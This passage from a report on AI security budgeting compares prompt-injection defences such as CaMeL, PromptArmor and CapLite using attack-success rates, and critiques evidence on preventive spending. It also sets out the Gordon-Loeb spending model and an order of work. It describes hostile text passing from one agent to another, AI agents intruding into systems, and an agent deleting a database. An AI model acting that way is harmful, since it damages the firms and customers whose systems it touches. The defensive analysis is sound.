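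The drawback is that the first model has to plan before the letter is read. If the letter mentions a second policy, an ordinary agent would look it up, but CaMeL can do so only if its program allowed for that.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises the original result as nearly all AgentDojo attacks stopped, with comparable task performance. Later tests confirm the security but show a much larger drop in completed tasks.

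| Test | Attacks that succeeded, without and with CaMeL | Effect on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, five models | 12.9% and 0.2% | Down 21.6 percentage points on average |
| Xu and colleagues, 15 mostly small models | 16.7% and 0.14% | Down from 59.4% to 24.9% |
| *The Devil is in the Context* | 17.5% and 2.5% | 27.5% completed with CaMeL |

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the lost tasks on a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance work. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points, so it may shrink as models get better at planning. One of the researchers also helped create CaMeL.

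Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, have the opposite interest, since they propose a rival to CaMeL. They tested models small enough to run on a firm's own machines. Many could not write working programs, and 68% of one model's programs failed to run. CapLite instead uses fixed software to check each action, and allows an email or payment only if the user's request states the recipient and the amount. None of 13,935 attempted attacks succeeded against CapLite, while 20 succeeded against CaMeL, but CapLite completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks.

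CaMeL is also slow and uses more computing. *AttriGuard* (2026), which presents another rival method, reports that CaMeL took an average of 165 and 105 seconds per task on two models, against roughly 32 to 41 seconds for its own method. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL needed about 2.8 times as much input text as an undefended agent on a typical task. That paper's simpler method, which cleans tool results before the agent reads them, did about as well on AgentDojo with less computing. But AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, and a cleaning step has to handle wording it has never seen, whereas CaMeL's restrictions do not depend on the wording.

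*The Devil is in the Context* has one of the few direct comparisons with a filter. The filter, PromptArmor, let 7.5% of attacks succeed and completed 90% of tasks, while CaMeL let 2.5% succeed and completed 27.5%. Every rate in the comparison is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases. That would mean three attacks succeeded against PromptArmor and one against CaMeL, which is too few to rank them on security, but the gap in completed tasks is too large to be chance.

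CaMeL's protection also has a gap when several agents work together. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, every attack that still succeeded had passed from one agent to another. The first agent copied hostile text into its instructions to the second, which trusted them. An extended version that sends instructions and outside data separately stopped all the attacks, but lowered task completion by about three more points. A firm whose agents give each other work should therefore test the whole chain of agents.

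For the insurer, a loss of 21.6 points would send 216 of every 1,000 tasks back to staff. That is too many for general office help, where a filter and narrow permissions are better. For payments and outgoing files, the insurer can avoid much of the loss by having developers write the steps once, so that no model has to plan them. The model would only read the letter and fill in the summary, and the software would take the recipient and the amount from the claims database.

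## Whether spending before an incident works

A filter can pass every test a firm sets and still prevent no incidents, because attackers may never try what it blocks, or may steal a key and bypass the model. To justify spending before an incident, a firm needs evidence that the money leads to fewer or cheaper incidents in practice. The evidence for ordinary controls, such as restricted access and timely software updates, is fairly encouraging, but it gives a poor measure of how much each control helps. No published study appears to have isolated any effect of spending specifically on securing AI systems.

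### Gartner's narrower meaning of "preemptive"

Most preventive work is dull. For example, the fictional insurer can narrow its assistant's permissions, delete old keys, install updates and stop keeping data it doesn't need. These are all pre-emptive defences in the ordinary sense, measures taken before an attack to prevent it or limit its damage.

Gartner (2025) uses "preemptive cybersecurity" differently, to mean products that use advanced AI to anticipate threats and neutralise them before they materialise.

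- Predictive threat intelligence looks for attacks in preparation. If someone registers a web address that closely resembles the insurer's, the product can block it before the first phishing email goes out.
- Deception plants fake servers, files or passwords. Staff have no reason to use them, so anyone who does is probably an intruder.
- Automated moving target defence keeps changing technical details of a system, such as its network addresses or how a program arranges its memory. An attacker's notes from Monday may then be useless on Tuesday.

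Preemptive security overlaps with detection and response. A fake password works only once an intruder has found it, so a firm could equally count it as detection. A month after the definition, Gartner (2025) included "AI-powered SecOps", or AI for the staff who watch for attacks and handle them, under the same trend in its October conference highlights. Much of that work is detection and response, which preemptive products are supposed to replace.

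Gartner forecast that preemptive security products would account for half of IT security spending by 2030, up from less than 5% in 2024. Some of that growth could come from relabelling, since vendors can decide which of their features to call preemptive.

Even if the forecast comes true, it will show what firms bought, not whether they had fewer incidents. Gartner's announcement does not compare incident rates between firms with and without the products. Gartner also warns "product and innovation leaders" against clinging to older strategies, so the announcement's audience includes companies that make and sell technology. A security manager who uses the forecast to support a budget request is in effect arguing that other firms are expected to spend too.

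### Autonomous exposure remediation

Gartner's list of technology trends for 2027 includes a more concrete idea, autonomous exposure remediation. Gibson reports that Gartner defines it as a set of capabilities that combine AI and automation to find, prioritise and fix vulnerabilities. *Gartner's top tech trends for 2027 expand—and constrain—AI capabilities* (Bednarz, 2026) describes systems that automatically test patches and deploy them into production. This adds repair to an older Gartner trend, continuous threat exposure management, which was mainly about continually assessing which of a firm's assets an attacker could reach and exploit.

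The argument for it is speed. According to 陶, vulnerabilities stay open for about 50 days on average, and AI finds them much faster than people can fix them. Suppose the insurer's systems acquire ten serious vulnerabilities a month. With a 50-day delay, about 17 are open at any time (10 × 50/30). A five-day delay would reduce that to fewer than two.

The number of patches is also growing. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Few firms could review that many by hand.

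This is ordinary patching done faster, and it is probably the most useful idea Gartner has put forward on the subject. But it cannot fix prompt injection, for which no patch exists. A system that changes production software also needs the same kind of access that made the damage at PocketOS possible. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, recently warned that ideas for autonomous AI defences are not yet mature enough to rely on (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). A cautious firm might let such a system update web browsers on its own, but have a person approve anything that affects the claims database.

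### Two experiments

The best evidence on prevention comes from experiments in which researchers decide who gets a defence. If they assign it at random, the groups should be alike in other ways, and a large difference in results is probably due to the defence. Such experiments are rare in security, and neither of the two below involved protecting an AI system.

The Tularosa study tested deception. More than 130 professional red teamers tried to break into a test network. The researchers varied whether the network contained decoy machines and whether they told the testers that it might use deception. This gave four groups:

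| | Told about deception | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys present | Both measures | Decoys only |
| No decoys | Warning only | Neither (the comparison group) |

In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-Based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) compared how far the testers got. Combining decoys with a warning had the largest effect on the attackers' behaviour. This is a little surprising, since one might expect a decoy to work best on someone who doesn't suspect it. Attackers who know about decoys probably start to doubt the real machines too. If so, a firm loses little by disclosing that it uses decoys.

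Much of the team worked for the US Department of Defense and had no product to sell. The participants were professionals, whereas many security experiments use students. But the study measured their progress through a test network rather than losses at a firm, and a criminal with months to spare may react differently from a tester with a deadline.

The testers were also human. AI agents may be easier to catch with decoys, because they tend to search a network exhaustively. If the insurer puts five decoys among 50 real machines, an intruder who tries ten machines at random has about a 65% chance of touching a decoy, and one that tries all 55 is certain to. This assumes the agent can't tell a decoy from a real machine, which nobody has established for the newest models.

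The other two technologies Gartner names have weaker support. Most tests of moving target defence are simulations or laboratory work. In *A Different Cup of TI?*, Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) compared the lists of warning signs sold by two leading threat intelligence vendors and found almost no overlap, even for attackers that both vendors tracked. Each vendor was evidently missing most of what the other had found, so a firm that buys one list may not be covered against most threats.

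#### Phishing training at UC San Diego Health

Phishing training, one of the most common preventive measures, achieved very little in the second experiment. For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months to about 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital group. They randomly assigned staff to different kinds of training, which appeared when someone clicked a phishing link, or to a group that got none.

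Trained staff failed the phishing simulations 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained staff. The choice of email made a much larger difference. Fewer than 2% of recipients fell for a request to reset an Outlook password, but about 31% fell for a supposed change to the holiday policy. How likely staff were to fail was not significantly related to how recently they had taken the annual security course.

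Cutting the click rate by 1.7 points does little to stop an attacker who needs only one victim. Suppose 50 of the insurer's staff receive the same phishing email, and each has a 10% chance of clicking. The chance that at least one clicks is 99.5%. If training lowers each person's chance to 8.3%, the chance that at least one clicks is still 98.7%.

In the same trial, people who completed an interactive version of the training were 19% less likely to fail later. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure and still mislead buyers, because staff who finish a training exercise are probably more careful to begin with than those who close the page, as most did within a minute. Comparing randomly assigned groups avoids this problem, and that comparison gives a much weaker result.

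One trial at one hospital group does not prove that all training is useless. A short, specific rule, such as which AI tools may receive customer data, is different from teaching people to spot a fake email. Still, a firm choosing between another training module and a technical control should probably choose the technical control. The researchers recommended two-factor login and password managers that won't fill in a password on the wrong website. Both still work when an employee has been fooled, just as a narrow permission still works when a model has been fooled.

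### Comparisons between firms

Nobody has randomly assigned security budgets to hundreds of firms, so most of the remaining evidence compares firms that made different choices.

Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, studied US healthcare organisations. They called an investment proactive if it came before a security failure and reactive if it came after one. They used a survival model, which analyses the time until an event occurs, to see how each kind of investment related to later failures.

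Proactive investment was associated with lower failure rates and was more cost-effective than reactive investment. The benefit was smaller when a regulator had required the investment. Kwon and Johnson attribute this to organisational learning. They argue that a hospital that chooses a control after studying its own weaknesses is more likely to pick the right one and use it properly than a hospital that buys a control to satisfy an inspector.

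This is the most direct evidence that timing matters, but hospitals that invest early may also have better managers, newer equipment and more money, and the study could adjust only for what the researchers measured. It also predates chatbots by nearly a decade. Many firms are now buying AI security products because an auditor or customer has asked whether they have one, so the result about regulation may be the most useful part of the study for them.

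#### Insurers' data on particular controls

Insurers and brokers know which customers made claims, and they ask about security before selling a policy. In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their claims. Some of its results were:

| Control | How much less likely an incident was |
|---|---:|
| Hardening (safe settings on servers and other systems) | 5.6 times |
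| Management of privileged accounts | 2.9 times |
| Prompt patching | 2.2 times |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.4 times |

The table is not a reliable guide to which controls to buy. A firm that hardens its servers usually does many other things well, and some of the effect attributed to hardening comes from those. Multiplying the figures for hardening and patching would give a twelvefold reduction, which is hard to believe. The figure for multi-factor authentication is low for a different reason. Insurers now expect nearly everyone to have it, so many firms say they do even if they use it on only some of their systems. Marsh McLennan sells advice on cyber risk as well as insurance, though it has no obvious reason to favour hardening over multi-factor authentication.

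The insurer Coalition, which also sells security monitoring, avoids the problem of self-reporting by scanning its customers' networks from the internet. It reported that customers with a particular type of Cisco firewall exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim in 2023. The scan reliably detects the firewall, but an old firewall may be a sign of an old network, so replacing only the firewall might lower the risk by much less than the ratio suggests.

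The UK government promotes an even bigger figure for Cyber Essentials, its certificate for five basic controls: firewalls, safe settings, updates, access control and malware protection. The government says organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims.

Some of that difference is probably real, because many criminals look for exactly the weaknesses that these controls remove. But the government published the headline figure without an adjustment for size or industry. Certification also comes with free insurance for many small British organisations, which tend to be less attractive targets than large ones. And an organisation that volunteers for an inspection probably expects to pass. Even if the true effect is well below 92%, the certificate would still be good value for a small firm because it is cheap.

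#### Why well-defended firms can look worse

Selection can also make prevention look harmful. In *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk*, Woods and Böhme (2021) reviewed studies of security and harm and found that simple comparisons sometimes link higher security spending, or even applying updates, with more compromises. They attribute this to threat, which is how hard attackers try, and exposure, which is how much a firm has for them to attack. Both increase a firm's security spending and the number of incidents it has.

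The invented figures below show how this works. In each row, strong defences halve the risk.

| Type of firm | Strong defences | Weak defences |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely attacked | 1 incident among 100 firms (1%) | 18 among 900 (2%) |
| Often attacked | 90 among 900 (10%) | 20 among 100 (20%) |
| All firms | 91 among 1,000 (9.1%) | 38 among 1,000 (3.8%) |

Most of the well-defended firms are ones that criminals attack often, so the bottom row alone makes strong defences appear to more than double the risk. Better monitoring adds to this false impression by revealing more incidents.

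When studies account for threat and exposure, Woods and Böhme find that security helps explain which firms suffer a compromise, especially if researchers measure security in several ways rather than with a single question. Accounting for exposure matters for AI because the firms that spend the most on AI security probably also run the most agents. A survey could easily find that buyers of AI security platforms have more AI incidents than other firms, but this would be almost no evidence about whether the platforms work.

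### IBM's access control figures

IBM's annual breach study is the most quoted source on prevention and AI. ComplexDiscovery reports that, in the 2026 edition, 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls, and that only 40% of all organisations studied applied any access controls to their AI models and data. Security Management quotes IBM as calling the outcome "predictable".

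Those two figures can be turned into an estimate of how much access controls help. Suppose there are 1,000 organisations like those in the study, and 20% of them had an AI breach. (The published share was 21%, which changes little.)

- AI breaches: 1,000 × 0.20 = 200
- AI breaches without proper controls: 200 × 0.92 = 184
- AI breaches with proper controls: 200 − 184 = 16
- Organisations with controls: 1,000 × 0.40 = 400
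- Organisations without controls: 1,000 − 400 = 600
- AI breach rate without controls: 184 / 600 ≈ 31%
- AI breach rate with controls: 16 / 400 = 4%

The calculation suggesting that access controls cut the risk of an AI breach by a factor of nearly eight has several faults, one of which is enough to invalidate it. It therefore doesn't show that access controls are one of the best investments in security.

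The two percentages can't be compared because they measure different things. The 92% lacked *proper* controls, which in IBM's report include role-based access and multi-factor authentication, while the 40% had *some* controls. An organisation with a weak password on its model server could count towards both figures.

Suppose 80 of the 200 organisations with an AI breach had some access controls (40%, as in the whole sample), but only 16 of those 80 had proper ones. IBM would still report that 92% lacked proper controls, yet the AI breach rate would be 20% both among organisations with some controls (80 of 400) and among those with none (120 of 600). The published figures are therefore compatible with either a large benefit from access controls or none.

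Hindsight adds to the doubt. After a breach, investigators look for whatever let the attacker in, and they usually find a missing or weak control. Someone whose AI system has just leaked customer records is unlikely to call its access controls proper, but someone at an identical firm that was never attacked might.

Because the study covers only breached organisations, the calculation can also show a difference where none exists. Suppose 10,000 firms have AI access controls and 10,000 don't, and each group has 100 AI breaches, so the controls make no difference. If the firms with controls are larger and busier, they might have 400 other breaches, while the firms without have 100. AI would then account for 20% of breaches at firms with controls (100 of 500) and 50% at firms without (100 of 200).

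The calculation could also understate the benefit. Firms that hardly use AI have no reason to control access to it and little chance of an AI breach, so they lower the breach rate in the group without controls. The 4% is also uncertain, because 8% of the roughly 126 affected organisations in the real sample is only ten. The year before, when IBM reported that 97% lacked proper controls, the remaining 3% was two or three organisations.

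Access controls are still among the first things a firm should pay for, because a narrow permission holds however an attacker words a prompt, and because in some incidents one restriction visibly limited the harm. Okta, for example, allowed Drift's token to work only from Drift's own network. IBM's percentages add little to these reasons, and a security manager should not use them to promise a board an eightfold reduction.

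### The $1.93 million saving

IBM's other well-known figure is a saving of $1.93 million from "extensive use of AI and automation in security". Breaches cost an average of $4.00 million at organisations that used these tools extensively and $5.93 million at organisations that used none. In 2025 the difference was $1.90 million.

The saving concerns AI used to defend ordinary systems, although people sometimes cite it as a return on AI security. A tool that sorts alerts about stolen laptops would count as such a use, but a narrower permission for the insurer's assistant probably would not.

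The saving also mostly reflects detection and response. Every organisation in the study had a breach, so the data leave out any breach that an AI tool prevented altogether. Comparing breach costs can show only how a tool reduced the cost of breaches that did happen, by finding the intruder sooner, containing the damage, or perhaps limiting what there was to steal.

The other figures fit this reading. Heavy users took 215 days on average to identify and contain a breach, compared with 280 for non-users. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that breaches resolved within 200 days cost $4.32 million on average, and longer ones $5.65 million. It also reports that detection, escalation and lost business make up about 63% of the total cost, and much of that keeps growing while an intruder remains inside. More than half of organisations used AI agents to detect and contain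 threats, but *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (Underhill, 2026) puts the share using them for vulnerability management, the more preventive job, at only 18%.

In the 2025 study, 30% of organisations used security AI extensively for prevention, 29% for detection, 26% for investigation and 27% for response. The study cannot count the breaches these tools may have prevented, so their true benefit could be larger than IBM's figure.

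It could also be much smaller. Short breaches cost $1.33 million less than long ones, so even if every non-user had a long breach and every heavy user a short one, $600,000 of the saving would remain unexplained. Very long breaches may account for some of the remainder, but so may differences between the firms. ComplexDiscovery notes that the study does not adjust for the maturity of a firm's security programme. A firm with skilled staff is likely both to buy such tools and to contain a breach quickly. In IBM's 2025 report, breaches cost an average of $5.22 million at organisations with a severe shortage of security skills and $3.65 million at those with little or no shortage. That $1.57 million difference is close to the one for AI tools, and the same firms may well account for both.

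Identity and access management covers the accounts, logins and permissions of people and programs. IBM's 2026 study links it with a breach cost $225,622 below average. This too is a correlation among firms that had a breach, so it doesn't show whether access management prevents breaches, which is its main purpose.

### What firms say they will spend

IBM (2026) also announced that organisations were starting to act on future risk "rather than waiting for an incident". It cited the 85% that planned to increase security spending after learning what the most advanced AI models could do in a cyber attack, compared with 64% that planned an increase after a breach.

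Both percentages measure intentions to spend more. A manager who expects spending to rise may not get the money approved, and the study did not check whether spending rose. The percentages also do not show that extra spending would prevent incidents.

The comparison between the two numbers is also weaker than it looks, because they cover different groups. The 64% is a share of all 602 organisations in the main study. The 85% comes from May 2026, when Ponemon contacted the same organisations again and 456 of them replied. Of those, 356 had heard of the new models, and about 303 of the 356 planned to spend more. Those 303 are 85% of the organisations that had heard of the models but only 66% of those that replied, which is close to 64%. Some of the 100 that had not heard of the models may also have planned an increase, but presumably for other reasons.

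All of these organisations had already suffered a breach, so their answers can't show how firms behave before their first incident. An organisation might also have had both reasons in mind when it answered in May. The post-breach figure also varies a good deal on its own, falling from 63% in 2024 to 49% in 2025.

More spending does not necessarily mean more prevention. Of the breached organisations that planned to spend more in 2025, 43% intended to buy threat detection and response tools, the most popular choice. Only 26% chose identity and access management, and the same share chose AI governance tools. Firms that have just had a breach seem to want to detect the next one faster, which is understandable when an intruder has been in their network for months.

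### The NCSC's view of AI-assisted attacks

The NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* on 24 November 2026, after attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. Martin quotes its main conclusion: "Nearly everything the NCSC has seen can be prevented" through good security practice. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses. The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run, but they were noisy and so easy to detect, at least for now.

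This is expert judgement. The NCSC did not measure the effect by comparing firms that followed its advice with firms that didn't, and like IBM's respondents, it was judging attacks after they had happened. But unlike IBM, it hears about incidents from many sectors and has no product whose sales depend on the answer. Its view also fits the intrusion at Hugging Face, in which an AI agent got in through conventional weaknesses.

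Preventable incidents can still be hard to prevent. Suppose the insurer has 2,000 keys and passwords for its software and looks after 99.5% of them properly. That leaves ten, and the NCSC warns that an agent can find a forgotten key within minutes when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. Good practice is therefore more valuable than it used to be, but any remaining lapses are also more likely to be found. Finding all ten keys first takes an inventory, regular searches and someone with time to follow up.

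The NCSC was describing AI-assisted attacks on any system, not attacks on AI. Its conclusion therefore supports spending on ordinary prevention but does not show how much to spend on protecting models. It also does not imply that good practice would eliminate prompt injection.

A week later, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) went further, saying that progress in the most advanced models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, and the NCSC advised firms to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours. The advice is still familiar, but a firm that takes 50 days to patch now falls far short of it.

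### Why nobody has measured AI-specific spending

Tests of filters, case studies and the studies of preventive spending above don't show whether firms that spend on AI security have fewer AI incidents than similar firms that don't. Tests of filters measure how many planted attacks a product blocks, and case studies show which restriction would have helped one victim. Among the studies of preventive spending, the experiments tested decoys and phishing training, the insurers' figures concern general controls, and IBM's saving concerns tools for defending ordinary systems.

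Serious incidents are rare at any one firm, so a trial of whether a security product prevents them has to be large. Suppose 10% of firms have a harmful AI incident in a year, and an AI security platform halves that to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, a trial would need about 430 firms with the platform and 430 without. If the platform cut the rate from 1% to 0.5%, the trial would need nearly 4,700 firms in each group. No vendor has that many customers willing to be assigned at random to get the product or go without it.

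An insurer that sells cyber policies might be able to test whether spending before an incident works. It could offer a free AI gateway to a random half of its business customers, then compare claims in the two halves. It would include customers who ignored the offer, to avoid comparing careful firms with careless ones. If few customers accepted, the trial would have to be even larger. The insurer would also need a fixed definition of an AI incident, or firms with a gateway would report more incidents simply because they had better logs.

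A single large firm can run a smaller version. If it already plans to introduce a filter or a new permission scheme across 40 teams, it can choose the order at random and compare the teams that have it with those still waiting. Breaches will be too rare to compare, but there may be enough near misses, wrongly blocked tasks and successful planted attacks. The planted attacks are the most useful measure because every team faces the same ones and the results don't depend on who happens to notice. Randomizing the order takes little extra work at the start of a rollout, but it can't be done after every team has the product.

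## Setting the budget and the order of work

Nobody has measured what AI-specific spending achieves, so a firm has to set its budget from estimates. It can use an economic model to work out how large a sensible budget might be and which estimates matter most. It can't use the model to decide what to do first, because that depends on which losses the firm could not survive and which weaknesses it can safely leave unfixed until someone attacks them.

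### The Gordon-Loeb model

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published the best-known model of security spending in 2002. It uses four quantities:

- v is the probability of a breach in the period if the firm spends nothing extra.
- L is the loss if a breach happens.
- z is the extra spending.
- S(z, v) is the probability of a breach that remains after the firm spends z.

Spending z lowers the expected loss from vL to S(z, v)L, so the net benefit is:

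[v − S(z, v)]L − z

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar spent on security reduces the probability of a breach by less than the dollar before it. A firm should therefore keep spending until the last dollar avoids one dollar of expected loss.

They worked out the best z for two classes of S. The first is v/(az + 1)^b, with b at least 1, and the second is v^(az + 1). In both, the parameter a measures how effective the spending is. For both classes, the best z is never more than vL/e, where e is about 2.718, so a firm should spend at most about 37% of its expected loss.

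The 37% figure is not a general law, though people often quote it as one. In 2006 Kjell Hausken showed that the best spend can be higher if the first dollars achieve little and later ones achieve more. That year Jan Willemson also found a function that meets Gordon and Loeb's own conditions and has a best spend of up to 50%. When he relaxed those conditions slightly, the best spend came close to 100%.

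Real projects can resemble the counterexamples. A firm with an expected loss of $1 million should spend $600,000 to replace its login system if the replacement would remove that loss and half a replacement would achieve nothing.

### A worked example

The simplest function in the first class is S = v/(az + 1). In this example, the fictional insurer has a 20% chance of a breach this year and would lose $5 million if it happened. Its a is 0.00001 per dollar, so the first $100,000 of spending halves the probability.

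- Expected loss without extra spending: 0.2 × $5,000,000 = $1,000,000
- Expected loss avoided by one more dollar: avL / (az + 1)²
- At the best z this equals 1, so (az + 1)² = avL = 10
- Best spend: (√10 − 1) / 0.00001 ≈ $216,000
- Remaining probability: 0.2 / √10 ≈ 6.3%
- Net gain: (0.2 − 0.0632) × $5,000,000 − $216,000 ≈ $468,000
- Gordon and Loeb's ceiling: $1,000,000 / e ≈ $368,000

If the insurer spent the full $368,000, its net gain would fall to about $418,000, so it should not treat the ceiling as a target. But small errors near the best spend hardly matter, because spending a round $200,000 would reduce the net gain by less than $1,000 from its maximum.

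Errors in *v* and *a* matter far more than errors in *L*, and both values are assumptions. IBM's breach study can't be used to estimate *v* because it covers only breached organisations, and no estimate of *a* has been published for AI security. The table keeps *L* at $5 million and varies the other two.

| Breach probability (v) | Best spend if $20,000 halves it | Best spend if $100,000 halves it | Best spend if $500,000 halves it |
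|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | $25,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 5% | $51,000 | $58,000 | $0 |
| 10% | $80,000 | $124,000 | $0 |
| 20% | $121,000 | $216,000 | $207,000 |
| 40% | $180,000 | $347,000 | $500,000 |

The best amount of extra spending is zero whenever avL is 1 or less, because even the first dollar then avoids no more than a dollar of expected loss. If $100,000 halves the probability, this is the case when the expected loss is $100,000 or less. The firm still has to pay for the existing controls that keep v at its current level.

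The best spend also depends on the choice of function. With the same v, L and a, Gordon and Loeb's second class gives a best spend of about $173,000 and a remaining probability of only 1.2%. The model therefore supports a budget in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars for this insurer, but the inputs aren't precise enough to justify giving a board a figure as exact as $216,228.

A break-even question is easier to answer. In the worked example, spending $200,000 cuts the probability of a breach by two-thirds, so it pays for itself if the expected annual loss without it is above $300,000. If a breach would cost $5 million, the board only has to decide whether it thinks the chance of one is above 6% a year.

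### The case for waiting

The model treats security as a single budget that the firm spends in advance. But a firm may have dozens of weak points and not know which one an attacker will choose, so it may waste whatever it spends on the others.

Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore studied this problem with a model they call the "iterated weakest link". In each round the defender chooses which threats to protect against. The attacker knows what every attack would cost and uses the cheapest. The defender can only estimate these costs, but each attack reveals the current weakest point. If those estimates are poor and late repairs cost no more than early ones, the defender may do best to protect little at first and then fix the weaknesses the attacker exploits.

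Card fraud in the UK followed this pattern. After banks introduced chip checks in shops and at cash machines, criminals moved to foreign cash machines that lacked them and to purchases where nobody sees the card. Many banks then began issuing card readers that check the PIN for online transactions.

Suppose the insurer has four possible weak points, each costing $50,000 to fix. Only one is easy enough to be worth attacking, but the insurer doesn't know which. Fixing all four costs $200,000. Waiting for an incident and then fixing the weak point it exposed costs $50,000 plus the damage, so waiting is cheaper if the damage is below $150,000. If the damage is $5 million, waiting costs $5.05 million.

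The insurer could also pay to find out which point is weakest. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) adds this option to Böhme and Moore's model. It treats early security engineering as spending that reduces the defender's uncertainty and raises the attacker's costs. If a $20,000 review found the weakest point, the insurer would spend $70,000 in total and avoid the incident. Real reviews don't always find it, but even a fairly good one could be better than both alternatives.

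*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) models a firm as a network of steps that an attacker can take, such as moving from a web server to the customer database. The defender divides a fixed budget among the steps, and each dollar spent on a step makes it more expensive for the attacker to use. After every attack, the defender shifts some of the budget towards the steps the attacker used.

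Over many rounds, the attacker's average profit against a reactive defender approaches what it would have been against the best defence fixed in advance. This holds even though the reactive defender starts out knowing none of the weaknesses, while the planner of the fixed defence knows them all.

The defender has to shift the budget gradually. In one of Barth and colleagues' examples, a web server and the database behind it are both worth attacking, and the best defence gives half the budget to each. If the defender moves everything to the database, the attacker can take the web server at no cost.

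### Whether the conditions hold for AI

The proof assumes that the firm survives each attack, can move its budget without penalty, and can see how the attacker got in. Each assumption is doubtful for some uses of AI.

A single loss can ruin a firm. If the insurer has $3 million in reserves, a $5 million breach could close it before it can learn from the incident. The Gordon-Loeb model also doesn't account for this risk, because it treats a 1% chance of losing $5 million as equal to a certain loss of $50,000. A firm in this position should spend more than the amount calculated with the model, buy insurance, or avoid using AI in the way that creates the risk.

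Attacks can also happen faster than a firm can budget for them. In the proof, the defender gets a turn after every attack, but an intruder like the agent at Hugging Face can try many routes before a manager has approved any spending. Automatic limits can respond at that speed if someone has set them up beforehand. AI agents currently leave many traces, though, so a firm with good logs may learn more from one attack than it used to.

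A firm that wants to move its budget can reassign staff within a week but may have to keep paying for a three-year software contract. Many firms also can't reconstruct what their AI agents did, so they would not know which weak point to fix.

The proof also measures success by the attacker's return. Nobody profits when an agent deletes a database by mistake, so the result has little bearing on agents' mistakes.

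The argument for reacting is stronger if a firm reacts to other firms' incidents. The insurer learned from the Drift thefts, without losing any data itself, that it should limit where its suppliers' keys work. A sensible compromise is to pay in advance for measures that limit a ruinous loss and for the ability to see and stop an attack. The firm can leave smaller weaknesses until its own records or other firms' incidents show which ones matter.

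### An order of work

The steps below, in order, apply that compromise to a firm that runs agents but does not build models. They can overlap, and a firm that finds an open server during the first step should close it the same day.

1. Make an inventory. It should list each AI system and agent with its owner, data, suppliers, keys and permissions. This comes first because it is cheap and shows where the rest of the money should go. To test it, pick 30 AI tools or accounts from invoices, network logs and cloud bills. If all 30 are on the list, the share missing is probably below 10%.

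2. Fix access control. Put a login on every model server, delete old keys, and limit where the remaining keys work and how much they can spend. These fixes work against human and automated intruders alike. The step is complete when a tester outside the firm's network cannot open any server without a login, and when every key fails from an unapproved address.

3. Narrow the agents' permissions and build a way to stop them. Permissions limit the damage even after an attacker has fooled the model. Test them without the model, by logging in as the agent and trying to open another customer's file or delete a record. Then have whoever is on duty stop an agent without warning. The drill is over only when its credentials no longer work, any agents it started have also stopped, and staff have returned its data to a safe state. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency includes all of this in its standard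 for government agents, which covers kill switches, rollback and recovery.

4. Check suppliers. They may hold the firm's data and keys, but this step comes after access control because the firm can restrict a key without waiting for a supplier to answer a questionnaire. For each supplier, somebody should be able to say what it holds, how long it keeps it and who can cut it off. Disconnecting one for an hour will show whether the answers are right.

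5. Make the logs usable. Firms should turn on basic logging on the first day, since it costs little. The larger job is to connect requests, documents and tool calls so that staff can learn from an attack. Choose an agent's action from three weeks ago and ask someone who was not involved to explain it within an hour. Also check that the agent's own account cannot delete the record.

6. Write and rehearse an incident plan. A plan reduces the cost of an incident more than its probability, and it relies on the inventory, the stop procedure and the logs. Run the rehearsal on a Friday evening, starting with a call from a supplier that has lost the firm's key. The team passes if it cuts off the key, identifies the affected customers and drafts the notice to the regulator within the legal deadline.

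7. Buy specialist products. By now the firm knows which gaps remain, and a filter or platform can use the inventory and logs that already exist. The purchase is justified if the product meets pass marks that the firm set in advance, on its own traffic and with the narrower permissions already in place.

### How the steps match the official frameworks

Three official texts cover most of this work. The first is the guidance on agents from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. The second is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, a European standard that national standards bodies had to adopt by 30 September 2026. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The third is the draft profile by Megas and colleagues, which adds AI considerations to the 106 outcomes in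 NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. The codes in the second column come from that framework.

| Step | Megas and colleagues | ETSI | Australian Signals Directorate and partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | ID.AM | 5.2.1-1: list assets and their connections | Compare a registry of agents with those actually running |
| Access control | PR.AA | 5.2.2-1: secure APIs, models and data | Use strong logins and short-lived credentials |
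| Agent permissions and stopping | PR.AA-05, RS.MI | 5.1.2-6: grant only what the function requires | Require human approval for high-impact actions; make agents stop when uncertain |
| Supplier checks | GV.SC | 5.1.2-4, 5.1.2-7 and 5.2.3: assess components and providers | Keep an approved list of tools and versions |
| Logging | PR.PS-04, DE.CM | 5.4.2-1: log system and user actions | Deny agents write access to logs |
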